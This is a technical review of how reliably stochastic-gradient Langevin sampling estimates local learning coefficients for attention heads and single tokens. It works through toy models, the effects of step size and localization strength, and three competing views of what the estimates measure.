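# How reliable are Langevin-sampling estimates of learning coefficients for single tokens and model components?

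## What the learning coefficient is and how Langevin sampling estimates it

The local learning coefficient, or learning coefficient for short, measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters of a trained neural network. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. Classical statistics measures a fitted model's complexity by its number of parameters. This measure suits neural networks poorly, because engineers can often delete a large share of a network's weights, or train a much smaller network to copy it, with little loss in performance. The learning coefficient works like half a parameter count, reduced for directions in which the parameters can move without making the network much worse.

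Watanabe's original learning coefficient describes a model's whole parameter space. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) defined a version for the neighborhood of one trained network and estimated it by random sampling, on networks of up to 100 million parameters. Researchers, many of them at the research group Timaeus, have since applied the same sampling to attention heads (transformer units that move information between positions in a text) and to single tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and predicts). They have also grouped heads and tokens by the results. The reliability of these groups depends on the sampler and on which number a paper reports, because at least five different quantities are treated as fine-grained estimates of the learning coefficient.

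### Loss, volume and the exponent

A neural network with parameters (weights) w maps an input x to a probability p(y|x, w) for each possible output y. In a language model, x is a stretch of text and y is the next token. The loss on one example is ℓ_xy(w) = −log p(y|x, w), which is small when the network gives the correct output y a high probability. The loss L(w) is the average of ℓ_xy(w) over the data. Training lowers L and ends at parameters w*. The theory relies on the assumption that w* is a local minimum of L, meaning that no nearby parameters have a lower loss.

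Now draw a small ball around w* and allow a little excess loss, t. Let V(t) be the volume of all settings in the ball whose loss stays below L(w*) + t. As t shrinks towards zero, the volume follows a power law:

V(t) ≈ c·t^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The full law has an extra factor (−log t)^(m−1), where m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m = 1, this factor equals 1. Lau and colleagues write the tolerance as ε, but this report uses t because ε also denotes the sampler's step size.

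For the loss L = w₁² + w₂², the parameter settings with loss below t fill a disc of radius √t and area πt. Halving t halves the area, so λ = 1. With d parameters and curvature in every direction, the volume is proportional to t^(d/2), so λ = d/2. The steepness of the valley changes only c.

If the second parameter has no effect, so that L = w₁², the low-loss settings form a strip of width 2√t and fixed length, and λ drops to 1/2 because the flat direction adds nothing to it. Lau and colleagues give a less obvious case, L = w₁²w₂⁴, for which λ = 1/4. The loss is zero along both axes. It rises so slowly away from the line w₂ = 0 that most of the low-loss area lies in a band around that line, with a width proportional to t^(1/4). At t = 0.0001, the area of the disc is about 0.0003, while t^(1/4) is 0.1. Neural networks have degenerate valleys like these, so half the parameter count overstates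 their learning coefficient.

Specifying the low-loss settings inside the ball takes −log₂ V(t) bits, up to a constant, and each halving of a small t adds λ bits. A low coefficient therefore means that a solution is easy to specify, but only relative to the model. Lau and colleagues show this with a one-parameter model for which a random lookup table is a simpler solution than the identity function. The model's output is w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is the random table. If the data follow f₁, the best setting is w = 1 and λ = 1/2. If they follow f₂, the best setting is w = 0, the loss near it rises as w¹⁶, and λ = 1/16.

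Smooth, invertible changes of the parameters' coordinates leave λ unchanged. Lau and colleagues' proof relies on the limit t → 0, since the volume at any fixed t does change with the coordinates. A different data distribution can change the coefficient at the same w*, because the data define L.

### From a volume to an average loss

Nobody can measure V(t) directly in a space of millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead draw parameter settings at random from a distribution that favors low loss, and record how high the loss of those draws is on average. The distribution is the localized posterior:

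p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² )

L is now the average loss over n training examples. The inverse temperature, nβ, weights the loss, and higher values keep the draws at lower loss. The localization strength, γ, sets how strongly a Gaussian term pulls the draws toward w*. This term replaces the ball in the definition of V(t), because the ball's hard edge makes sampling awkward.

A short calculation shows why the average loss of the draws contains λ. Leave the pull aside and suppose that nβ is large, so that only small excess losses matter. By the volume law, the amount of parameter space with an excess loss close to t is proportional to the derivative of V, that is, to t^(λ−1). The posterior multiplies this by e^(−nβt). The excess loss of a random draw then has a density proportional to t^(λ−1)·e^(−nβt), which is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying the mean excess loss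 by nβ leaves λ. With ⟨L⟩ for the average loss over the draws, the estimator is:

λ̂ = nβ·( ⟨L⟩ − L(w*) )

In the quadratic valley each parameter contributes an average excess loss of 1/(2nβ), and the two together give λ̂ = 1, as they should.

Lau and colleagues derive the formula differently, starting from the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the integral of exp(−n·L) over the ball. For large n it grows as n·L(w*) + λ·log n. Watanabe had shown for the global case that the posterior average of n·L matches the free energy in both leading terms if β = 1/log n, the theoretically recommended temperature. Lau and colleagues replace the free energy with that average and solve for λ to get the estimator.

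### The sampler and its settings

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011, produces approximate draws from such a distribution. Older samplers compute a gradient over the entire training set at every step. SGLD uses a small random batch, so a step costs roughly as much as an ordinary training step. From the current setting w, one update is:

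Δw = (ε/2)·( −nβ·∇L_B(w) + γ·(w* − w) ) + noise, with noise drawn from N(0, ε)

L_B is the average loss on the batch B, and ∇ is the gradient. The gradient term moves w in the direction that lowers the batch loss, the γ term pulls w back towards the trained parameters, and the noise term adds an independent random amount with variance ε to each parameter. With exact gradients and vanishingly small steps, the sampled values of w would in the long run follow the localized posterior.

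Lau and colleagues' procedure starts the walk at w*. At each step, the program picks a batch, records the batch loss at the current w and applies the update. Recording the losses takes little extra computation because the gradient already requires them. At the end, the program averages the recorded losses, subtracts the full-dataset loss at w* and multiplies by nβ. One such run is a chain, and each recorded parameter setting is a draw. The user has to choose the following settings.

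| Setting | Where it enters |
|---|---|
| Step size, ε | Scales the gradient and the pull in every update; sets the variance of the noise |
| Inverse temperature, nβ | Multiplies the gradient in the update, and again the loss difference in the estimator |
| Localization strength, γ | Multiplies the pull towards w* |
| Batch size | Number of examples behind each gradient and, usually, each recorded loss |
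| Burn-in | Early part of the chain, which the average leaves out |
| Draws per chain | Number of recorded settings in one chain's average |
| Number of chains | Independent runs from the same w*, over which the estimate averages |

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled a transformer of 3 million parameters with ε = 0.001, nβ = 30 and γ = 300. With these values, the update above moves each weight 15% of the way back to its trained value, subtracts 0.015 times the batch gradient and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.03. For their per-token results, they used batches of 16 and four chains of 100 draws. Burn-in can take up most of a chain. In tests on deep linear networks (networks without any nonlinearity), Lau and colleagues kept only the last tenth of each chain.

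The value of nβ depends on what counts as one example. A language model's loss is usually an average over all positions in a text. Baker and colleagues use texts of 1,024 tokens, each with 1,023 predictions, and they note that anyone who treats the whole text as a single example should divide their β by 1,023.

A common variant, preconditioned SGLD, sets a separate step size for each parameter based on the recent size of that parameter's gradients. Baker and colleagues used plain SGLD.

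### Five quantities that share the machinery

Work on attention heads and tokens changes one of three parts of this procedure: which weights are allowed to move, which data are used to compute the loss that guides the chain, or which data are used to compute the loss that is averaged at the end. The resulting estimates have similar names but measure quite different things.

#### The weight-refined coefficient of one component

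Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, hold every weight fixed except those of one component C, such as an attention head. Write the parameters as w = (u, v), with v for the weights inside C and u for all the others. The chain then explores only v, with the target

p(v) ∝ exp( −nβ·L(u*, v) − (γ/2)·‖v − v*‖² )

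and the estimate is

λ̂(C) = nβ·( ⟨L⟩_C − L(w*) )

where the subscript C marks an average over draws in which only the component moves. In code the restriction is a projection: the program computes the ordinary update and keeps only the part that falls on C. Wang and colleagues applied this to the 16 heads of a small transformer with two layers and no MLP blocks, and followed each head's estimate through training.

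The coefficients of the parts need not add up to the coefficient of the whole. If L = (w₁ + w₂)², each weight has a coefficient of 1/2 when it varies alone, and the pair also has a coefficient of 1/2 when both vary. If L = w₁²w₂² and both weights are zero, moving either one alone never changes the loss, so each has a coefficient of 0, yet the pair has a coefficient of 1/2. A head's coefficient thus describes how the loss responds to that head while the rest of the network is held fixed, and does not capture a degeneracy that requires two heads to move together.

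#### The data-refined coefficient

All the weights can move while the data change. Let L′ be the average loss on some chosen distribution q′, say computer code. Wang and colleagues then use L′ both to steer the chain and to compute the average:

λ̂(q′) = nβ·( ⟨L′⟩_q′ − L′(w*) )

The subscript again indicates what the chain samples. The two refinements can be combined, and Wang and colleagues mostly report the combined version, which measures one head on code from GitHub or on text that follows the predictions of a one-layer transformer. For example, they used it to distinguish two heads whose coefficients on the ordinary training data were nearly equal. The definition assumes that w* is a local minimum of L′, but training lowered L, so w* is not guaranteed to be one.

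#### One token's share of the model's estimate

It is also possible to leave the chain exactly as it was and to record more. While all the weights move under the ordinary loss L, the program notes the loss of one particular token (or image, or any other input) at every draw:

λ̂_xy = nβ·( ⟨ℓ_xy⟩ − ℓ_xy(w*) )

Since averaging is linear, the mean of these shares over a set of tokens is the model's λ̂ for that set. The same group of chains can be used for every token. The online essay *Interpreting Complexity* computes these shares, which it calls "per-sample LLCs" (LLC stands for local learning coefficient), mainly for images of handwritten digits in a classifier that had learned some deliberately wrong labels. It also records the whole sequence of loss changes along a chain, called a "trace", and compares inputs by their traces.

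The average loss over all the data determines where the draws go, and the input's own loss is only evaluated at those draws. The share is therefore not the volume exponent of anything belonging to that input, despite its name.

#### A coefficient sampled on a single input

What the phrase "learning coefficient of one input" most naturally suggests is a separate chain that follows that input's loss and no other:

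p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ·ℓ_xy(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² )

λ̂_own(xy) = nβ·( ⟨ℓ_xy⟩_xy − ℓ_xy(w*) )

The data-refined coefficient becomes this one when q′ consists of a single input. Wang and colleagues apply it only to whole distributions, and nobody seems to have published an application to single tokens, which would require new chains for each token. The single-input coefficient matters mainly because readers can easily mistake a token's share for it.

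#### The per-token susceptibility

Baker and colleagues work with a covariance. They borrow the idea from physics, where a susceptibility measures how much a material responds to a weak external field. Their "field" is a small change in the data: the mixture (1 − h)·q + h·q′ replaces the training distribution q. Their "response" is the change in an observable of one component,

φ_C(w) = L(u*, v) − L(w*)

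which is the rise in loss that comes from moving the component's weights alone. The susceptibility is the derivative of the posterior average of φ_C with respect to h, at h = 0, divided by nβ. Baker and colleagues prove that this derivative equals minus a covariance under the unchanged posterior, so there is no need to sample on altered data. When q′ puts all its weight on one token y in one context x, the result is

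χ_xy = −Cov( φ_C, ℓ_xy − L )

A token gets a negative value if changes to the component's weights that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the token's loss relative to the average loss. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's mean over tokens before interpreting the sign. They then say that a head "expresses" a token if the value is negative and "suppresses" it if the value is positive.

Their estimator mixes two kinds of chains. The formal definition of φ_C contains a delta function that pins the other weights at u*, so Baker and colleagues compute every average that involves φ_C from chains in which only C moves. The remaining average does not involve φ_C, and they take it from chains in which the whole model moves:

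χ̂_xy = −⟨φ_C·(ℓ_xy − L)⟩_C + ⟨φ_C⟩_C·⟨ℓ_xy − L⟩

This quantity combines averages from two chains, so it differs from the component chain's own covariance (with the minus sign) by ⟨φ_C⟩_C·( ⟨ℓ_xy − L⟩ − ⟨ℓ_xy − L⟩_C ). The factor ⟨φ_C⟩_C is the component's weight-refined coefficient divided by nβ, so that coefficient enters the susceptibility as a multiplier. The full-model average ⟨ℓ_xy − L⟩ is the same for every head, so all of a token's susceptibilities depend on it.

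In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used preconditioned SGLD to estimate the same covariance for every attention head of Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They did this for 780,000 tokens in context, listed each token's values as a vector, and looked for clusters among the vectors.

#### The five side by side in a toy model

A toy model with two weights and two equally common inputs shows how far the quantities can differ. The inputs have losses ℓ₁ = w₁² and ℓ₂ = w₂², so L = (w₁² + w₂²)/2 and w* = (0, 0). The component is w₁ alone. Without the localization term, each weight varies around zero with variance 1/(nβ) in an ordinary chain, and the formulas can be evaluated exactly.

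| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Learning coefficient of the whole model | 1 |
| Weight-refined coefficient of w₁ | 1/2 |
| Data-refined coefficient, three quarters of the data being input 1 | 1 |
| Share of input 1 | 1 |
| Coefficient sampled on input 1 alone | 1/2 |
| Susceptibility of w₁ to input 1, covariance within the component chain | −0.5/(nβ)² |
| Susceptibility of w₁ to input 1, estimator of Baker and colleagues | −0.75/(nβ)² |

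Input 1 has a share of 1 but a coefficient of 1/2 on its own loss. These differ because L averages over two inputs, so input 1's loss counts at half strength in the ordinary chain and w₁ has twice the variance that it has in a chain on input 1 alone. Both susceptibilities change sign for input 2, which does not depend on w₁. The positive value arises because the covariance compares the token's loss with the average, which rises when w₁ moves while input 2's loss stays the same. A positive susceptibility can therefore mean either that a token's loss stays the same when the average rises or that it falls.

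The susceptibility is only loosely linked to how the refined coefficient changes as the data shift, though Baker and colleagues describe it as "a kind of 'rate of change'" of that coefficient. In the toy model, the weight-refined coefficient for w₁ stays at 1/2 however much of the data is input 1, so its rate of change is zero, yet the susceptibility is not zero. The refined coefficient uses the loss on the shifted data, whereas the susceptibility still uses the original loss. When Baker and colleagues derive the link, they let the observable change with the data, but their working definition of φ_C omits this dependence.

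## Three views of how far the estimates can be trusted

For a real network, unlike the toy model, researchers have only the sampler's output, and they hold three views of how far to trust it. On the calibration view, a well-tuned sampler measures real loss geometry, because it returns the right coefficient in networks whose true coefficient has been derived mathematically. On the comparison view, the absolute values depend on the settings, but differences between estimates at the same settings are informative. On the displacement view, draws at practical settings move the weights so far that the model's predictions change, so the estimates describe something other than the neighborhood of w*. The first two views are compatible, and some researchers hold both.

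### The calibration view

Lau and colleagues claim accuracy for one kind of model, deep linear networks, because there they can compare their estimates with theoretical coefficients. A deep linear network only multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, but many sets of matrices have the same product, so its loss has degenerate valleys.

Calibration matters because no theorem guarantees that SGLD works on such a loss. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) reviewed the existing convergence proofs and found that they assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient exceeds that limit when N is 2 or more.

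A single weight with loss L = w⁴ shows the problem. With ε = 0.001 and nβ = 30, and without the noise and the pull, one update turns w into w·(1 − 0.06·w²). At w = 1, the weight moves slightly towards zero. Once |w| exceeds about 5.8, each step lands farther out on the opposite side of zero, and the weight diverges. A chain that starts at zero is very unlikely to get that far in a few hundred steps, but an endless chain would eventually get there, so proofs about the long run fail even where short chains behave well.

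Without a proof, Hitchcock and Hoogland relied on a test. Faithful draws from around w* must reflect the volume law, so a good sampler should recover λ. They checked this on deep linear networks whose exact coefficients they could compute. Their test was stricter than that of Lau and colleagues, who compared their estimates with the smallest coefficient of any optimal setting of the network, which is only a lower bound on the true value. Hitchcock and Hoogland conclude that samplers of this type do extract local information, and they call the lack of a theoretical explanation an open problem.

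The test is not enough to support the calibration view. All five samplers that Hitchcock and Hoogland tried were right on average at some step size, but a researcher studying an attention head has no known true value to tune against. Hitchcock and Hoogland also acknowledge that deep linear networks are only one class of degenerate model. The theorem behind the estimator does not provide the missing support, because it assumes a bounded region and an amount of data that grows without limit. The Gaussian pull sets no hard boundary, so Hitchcock and Hoogland say the theorem does not cover their experiments. Lau and colleagues add that practitioners use the same data to find w* and to estimate the coefficient there, though Lau and colleagues saw no harm from this in their own experiments.

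A correct λ̂ is also weak evidence that the estimates for single tokens are correct. In the toy model with L = (w₁² + w₂²)/2, suppose a faulty sampler gives w₁ a variance of 1.5/(nβ) and w₂ a variance of 0.5/(nβ), when both should be 1/(nβ). The errors cancel in the average loss, so λ̂ is still 1. But input 1's share comes out as 1.5 and input 2's as 0.5, when each should be 1. A sampler can therefore pass the deep-linear test and still get every token's share wrong. It can also get susceptibilities wrong, because they depend on covariances as well as averages.

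### The comparison view

Hitchcock and Hoogland observe that in many applications, relative changes in the coefficient matter more than its absolute value. For example, a researcher may only want to know whether it rises or falls during training. They therefore also scored each sampler by its order preservation rate, the fraction of pairs of estimates ranked in the same order as the true coefficients. A sampler that returned half of every true value would get a perfect score on this measure.

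In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and begins to generalize only much later. They keep the sampler's settings fixed across runs and interpret the estimates' absolute values only up to a scale that depends on the estimator. They describe this as their own practice without asking others to follow it.

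This practice is enough to test their main prediction. For a two-layer network with K hidden units that has learned addition modulo p, they derive a learning coefficient of K(3p − 1)/2. Doubling K should therefore double the estimate, even if the sampler multiplies every value by the same unknown constant. Their estimates did grow linearly with K.

The weak point is the assumption of a common constant. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the value that a perfect sampler would return when the loss is exactly quadratic:

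λ̂ = ½ · Σᵢ nβ·μᵢ / (nβ·μᵢ + γ)

Here μᵢ is the curvature of the loss in direction i. A direction adds almost ½ to the estimate if nβ·μᵢ is much larger than γ, and almost 0 if nβ·μᵢ is much smaller. A change in γ therefore affects shallow directions far more than steep ones.

This can reverse the ranking of two components. For example, if component A has two directions of curvature 100 and component B has ten of curvature 0.1, their true coefficients are 1 and 5. The table shows the estimates at nβ = 30.

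| Localization strength | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 300 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| γ = 1 | 1.00 | 3.75 |

Each row compares the two components at fixed settings, but their order differs between rows. Fixing the settings makes a comparison repeatable but does not guarantee that it ranks the components by their learning coefficients. Following one network through training poses a similar problem. The same noise disturbs small weights proportionally more than large ones, so an estimate can change just because the weights have grown.

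A critic on an online forum doubts that the signal is useful on its own, even within a single training run. The critic trained a toy network that squeezes sparse features into two dimensions and looked for a sudden jump in the effective rank of its weights, the number of dimensions they use in practice. In runs with a clean jump, the coefficient was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. But only about a quarter of 20 training seeds produced a clean jump. The coefficient also drifted roughly three times as much at a sparsity level where no jump occurs as it did at the usual level.

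The critic concludes that the coefficient is too noisy to be the only measure of progress towards a circuit (a group of components that together carry out a computation), and recommends it only as confirmation alongside other measures. The threefold difference is weak evidence of noise, because the coefficient depends on the data, which changes with the sparsity. The difference does show, for one toy network, that a drifting coefficient is not by itself a sign that a circuit is forming.

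### The displacement view

Ji and colleagues begin with a definition of "nearby." They count a draw as local only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The model's predictions differ from the original ones by at most 0.02 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.
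- The loss changes by at most 0.1 nats, and the accuracy by at most two percentage points.
- No weight matrix or bias vector moves by more than half its typical size.

They argue that SGLD cannot satisfy these conditions and still measure the loss. If the gradient and the pull have little effect, the injected noise alone spreads each weight by about √(ε·s) after s steps. In one of their sweeps, with ε = 0.000025 and 160 steps, this spread is 0.063, more than twice the size of the typical weight in Pythia-1B, the billion-parameter language model they studied.

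A smaller step size only delays the problem, because a chain's eventual spread depends on the loss and on γ. A stronger pull would keep the draws close, but Ji and colleagues calculate that holding each weight to within about 5% of its typical size takes a γ of around 700,000. At that strength the gradient has almost no influence, and the chain samples little more than the Gaussian created by the pull. They therefore conclude that the region has to be imposed on the draws, because tuning the chain cannot produce it.

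The estimator's formula creates a related conflict between keeping draws local and obtaining large estimates. If no draw changes the loss by more than 0.1 nats, λ̂ cannot exceed 0.1·nβ, which is 3 at the value Baker and colleagues used, nβ = 30. Their transformer has 3 million parameters, so a coefficient of even a thousandth of half the parameter count would be 1,500. No sampler could produce that estimate at that temperature from draws that stay local in this sense. The theory avoids the conflict by letting nβ grow without limit.

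Ji and colleagues treat estimates from chains that leave the region as responses to a finite perturbation, which show how much the loss rises after a large random displacement. In Pythia-1B, these responses mostly reflected growth in the loss beyond what its curvature at w* accounts for. This growth followed a trend shared across the model and did not distinguish the role of any one component. For local measurements, they used other sampling methods and accepted only draws inside the region. They also replaced the usual loss with the divergence from the model's original predictions, which makes w* an exact minimum.

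A defender of calibration can reply that the chains were too short. In the test that Ji and colleagues ran with the reference software's standard settings, γ was 100 and the smaller of two step sizes was 0.00001. At that step size, the pull toward the starting point undoes only about 8% of an early displacement over 160 steps, so these chains were still spreading and had not reached the localized posterior. Their positions are better evidence of what the noise does in a short run than of where a converged chain would settle.

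Baker and colleagues' settings avoid this particular problem. With a pull of 15% per step, a weight that the loss does not constrain settles within a few dozen steps at a spread of about 0.06. Whether that spread counts as local depends on the size of the weights in their model. Ji and colleagues tested only Pythia-1B, on bracket matching.

### Where the views part

The three views differ on five questions. The table gives the answers each view implies, although the researchers have not all answered these questions themselves. None of the four papers discussed here tests single tokens, so the last two rows extend the arguments beyond their evidence.

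| Question | Calibration view | Comparison view | Displacement view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sampler reach its target distribution? | Yes, close to w*, if the step size is right | It need not, as long as its errors preserve the comparison | Not in short chains, where noise outruns the gradient and the pull |
| Does that target isolate local geometry? | Yes, as the match with known coefficients suggests | Only in part, since γ and nβ affect the values | No, unless the draws are confined to the region |
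| What does a negative value mean? | A fault, since λ cannot be negative: bad settings, or a w* that is not a minimum | The absolute value is wrong, but differences may still be informative | The chain has found lower loss than at w*, so the value reflects a move away from the starting point |
| Is one token's estimate larger than its error? | Yes, with enough draws and chains | Only if tokens differ by more than repeated chains do | Perhaps, but a precise value can still describe the wrong region |
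| Do groupings survive a change of settings? | Yes, between any two well-tuned settings | Not necessarily, since only comparisons at the same settings count | Perhaps, while the draws stay far from w*; they may change once the draws are local |

The first two questions are easy to confuse. A longer chain or a better sampler can bring the draws closer to the localized posterior, but neither can make that posterior narrower. If the posterior extends beyond the region where predictions hold, even a perfect sampler will estimate the wrong quantity. Experiments on deep linear networks test the sampler's accuracy and the posterior's width together, so a correct estimate there does not show which would fail in a transformer.

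More chains only partly help with the fourth question. Chains that all start at w* and stop after the same few hundred steps can give nearly identical estimates, even when longer runs would move all of them to a different value. Their agreement therefore measures random error but not their shared bias.

A grouping that persisted when the settings changed would be consistent with all three views, because draws far from w* can also produce stable groups. It would be more informative if a grouping did not persist between two well-tuned settings. That would count mainly against the calibration view, since only that view requires the grouping to persist.

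## Step size and whether the sampler recovers known values

Whether SGLD reaches its target distribution depends heavily on the step size, ε. If ε is too small, the chain is still close to w* when it stops, and the estimate is too low. If ε is too large, the draws spread too widely and the estimate is too high. Both errors have exact formulas for a quadratic loss with one weight. There are no such formulas for neural networks, and no general proof that the sampler is accurate on them, so researchers test it on networks whose coefficients they know.

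### An exactly solvable case

Take the loss L(w) = ½hw², with its minimum at w* = 0. The curvature h plays the same role as μ in the formula from Ji and colleagues. The true learning coefficient is ½ for any positive h. The gradient is hw, so with exact gradients the SGLD update becomes

w_new = (1 − εa/2)·w + noise of variance ε, where a = nβh + γ

The noise is independent of w, so one step changes the variance v of the weight to (1 − εa/2)²·v + ε. The chain settles when this equals v. Expanding the square gives v·(εa − ε²a²/4) = ε, and therefore

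v = 1 / ( a·(1 − εa/4) )

The localized posterior has variance 1/a, so finite steps inflate the variance by a factor of 1/(1 − εa/4). The average excess loss is ½hv, which the estimator multiplies by nβ:

λ̂ = ½ · (nβh/a) · 1/(1 − εa/4)

The factor nβh/a is the effect of the pull, and the last factor is the effect of the step size. The last factor grows without limit as εa approaches 4. When εa is 4 or more, the chain never settles, because each update moves the weight to the other side of zero, at least as far away as it was before, and the noise accumulates.

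A chain that starts at w* also needs time to spread. After s steps, its variance is 1 − (1 − εa/2)^(2s) times the settled value. The table gives the expected estimate for nβh = 100 and γ = 0, where the true value is 0.5.

| Step size | From the loss at step 200 | After the chain settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.091 | 0.500 |
| 0.0001 | 0.434 | 0.501 |
| 0.001 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| 0.01 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
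| 0.02 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.03 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 0.04 | 400 | never settles |

At ε = 0.02 the estimate is twice the true value, even though the run looks healthy, with recorded losses fluctuating around a steady level. The error is easy to detect here because the estimate exceeds half the number of weights, the upper limit for any learning coefficient. This check is much weaker for a neural network, whose true coefficient may be so far below the limit that an estimate could double without exceeding it.

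The estimates in the middle column cross the true value somewhere between ε = 0.0001 and ε = 0.001, where the underestimate from stopping early cancels the overestimate from finite steps. A correct estimate at a single step size is therefore weak evidence that the sampler works. Agreement across a wide range of step sizes is better evidence, so practitioners look for a plateau when they calibrate.

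Plain SGLD uses the same step size in every direction, even though the curvature differs between directions. The steepest direction limits how large ε can be, and the shallowest determines how long the chain must run. Suppose γ = 0 and the steepest direction has 10,000 times the curvature of the shallowest. If εa is 0.4 in the steepest direction, the variance there is 11% too large. The shallowest direction reaches less than 2% of its full variance after 400 steps, and only about 86% after 50,000.

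The error also differs between components, so it can reverse a ranking, as the localization strength can. At ε = 0.03 and γ = 0, a single weight with nβh = 100 has a true coefficient of 0.5 but an estimate of 2.0. Three weights, each with nβh = 10, have a combined true coefficient of 1.5 and an estimate of 1.62.

The pull also counts toward the limit. With the settings of Baker and colleagues (ε = 0.001, nβ = 30, γ = 300), the pull alone inflates the variance by 8% in every direction. In a quadratic valley, the sampler would diverge along any direction with a curvature above about 123.

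### Extra noise from small batches

SGLD computes its gradient on a small batch, which adds a random error. If this error has variance s², the update multiplies it by εnβ/2, and the settled variance becomes

v = ( 1 + ε·(nβ)²·s²/4 ) / ( a·(1 − εa/4) )

*Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (Paulin and Whalley, 2026) contains the same expression in different notation, for a target with a = 1. For a batch of m independent examples, s² is the variance of a single example's gradient, divided by m.

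One example is estimating the mean of data with variance 1, where the loss on a data point x is ½(x − w)². The curvature and the variance of a single data point's gradient are then both 1. With nβ = 100, the noise from using batches of 16 raises the estimate from 0.513 to 0.59 at ε = 0.001 and from 0.667 to 1.71 at ε = 0.01. The chain does not diverge until ε reaches 0.04, so batch noise can more than double an estimate without causing the numerical failure that would warn the user.

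Near the minimum of a model whose probabilities match the data, the variance of one example's gradient equals the curvature. Without the pull, this effect then adds a term nβ/m times as large as the step-size error, εa/4. Raising the inverse temperature therefore requires larger batches or smaller steps.

### Why no general guarantee covers neural networks

A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so a step size that is stable at one point is stable at every point. No step size is stable everywhere for a deep linear network with N ≥ 2 layers, because its loss is a polynomial of degree 2N and its curvature grows without limit.

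Hitchcock and Hoogland identified this obstacle in their review of the convergence proofs, where they describe two kinds of assumption. Many proofs require that the gradient differ between any two parameter settings by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them, which caps the curvature everywhere. Others require an auxiliary function that has bounded second derivatives and stays above the squared gradient, up to a constant. Both conditions fail for deep linear networks with two or more layers. This can also affect the algorithm itself, because a 2011 theorem they cite shows that the full-gradient version diverges if the gradient grows faster than linearly.

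They prove this incompatibility only for deep linear networks and think it likely holds for degenerate losses in general. A proof for a bounded parameter region may be possible, but it would not explain their results, since nothing confines their chains to such a region. They regard what determines the region a chain visits in practice as central to explaining why these samplers work.

Two theory papers from 2026 each cover part of the problem. Paulin and Whalley treat SGLD with finite steps and noisy gradients, but they assume that the curvature of the target's negative log density lies between two fixed positive bounds in every direction. They also assume that the batch gradient is unbiased and that its error varies smoothly with the parameters. For small enough steps, the chain then has a unique long-run distribution. Its distance from the target is at most proportional to ε if the gradient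 error has a finite fourth moment, and at most proportional to √ε if only the variance is finite.

They show why the fourth moment matters using a gradient error that is almost always zero and occasionally very large. If the spikes become rarer and larger while the error's variance stays constant, the distribution of draws changes shape but keeps the same variance. The learning-coefficient estimate for a quadratic loss depends only on that variance, so it doesn't change. A susceptibility is a covariance between losses, which for quadratic losses involves fourth powers of the weights, so it does change. Rare extreme gradients could therefore distort per-token susceptibilities in a chain whose learning coefficient looks normal.

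The curvature assumption excludes the cases that matter here. If the loss itself curved upwards in every direction, the learning coefficient would be half the parameter count, and there would be no need to estimate it. The Gaussian pull can add curvature in flat directions, but it cannot limit the curvature far from w*, so the theorem still does not cover deep linear networks.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies degenerate valleys. It analyses the continuous-time process that SGLD approximates when its steps are very small, with exact gradients and in the limit of large inverse temperature. The loss only has to be non-negative and locally expressible as a power series. In this limit, the process moves along the set of zero-loss parameters and is drawn towards points with lower learning coefficients.

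The loss L = w₁²w₂⁴ illustrates this drift. Its coefficient is 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0 away from the origin, and 1/4 on the line w₂ = 0. Larsson argues heuristically that, for losses of this form, a process that starts on the line w₁ = 0 wanders until it reaches the origin and then stays on the line w₂ = 0. An estimate from a very long chain could therefore reflect the coefficient of a more degenerate nearby point instead of that of the starting point. According to Larsson, adding a pull of fixed strength does not remove the effect. However, Larsson proposes this limiting motion without proving that the process converges to it, and does not analyze finite steps.

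### The first tests on deep linear networks

Because there is so little theory, the case for the sampler rests on experiments. The first version of Lau and colleagues' paper, from 2023, recovered known coefficients only in toy models with two parameters. The large tests came in February 2024, when *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) used deep linear networks with roughly 1,000 to 100 million parameters. A later version of Lau and colleagues' paper also reports tests at this scale.

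Furman and Lau randomly chose each network's depth, layer widths and often a reduced rank for its matrices. Most estimates fell close to the theoretical values, and they stayed accurate when w* came from ordinary training instead of being a known optimum. Larger networks needed smaller steps and longer chains, with the step size falling from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the smallest networks to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest and the chains growing from 10,000 to 50,000 steps.

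They also checked a small nonlinear network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. No theoretical value exists for it, so they compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which uses the full dataset and removes the step-size error by accepting or rejecting each proposed step. The two methods gave nearly the same estimates on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This is direct evidence that finite steps and batch noise did little harm in this network. However, both samplers used the same step size, so the comparison would not reveal a shared error from stopping too early.

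MALA's acceptance rule also gives a way to detect steps that are too large. Furman and Lau compute the probability with which MALA would have accepted an SGLD step, without rejecting any, and recommend tuning ε until the average is between 0.9 and 0.95. Lower values indicate numerical error and call for smaller steps. (The paper prints "increase" for this case, which contradicts its own explanation and is probably a slip.)

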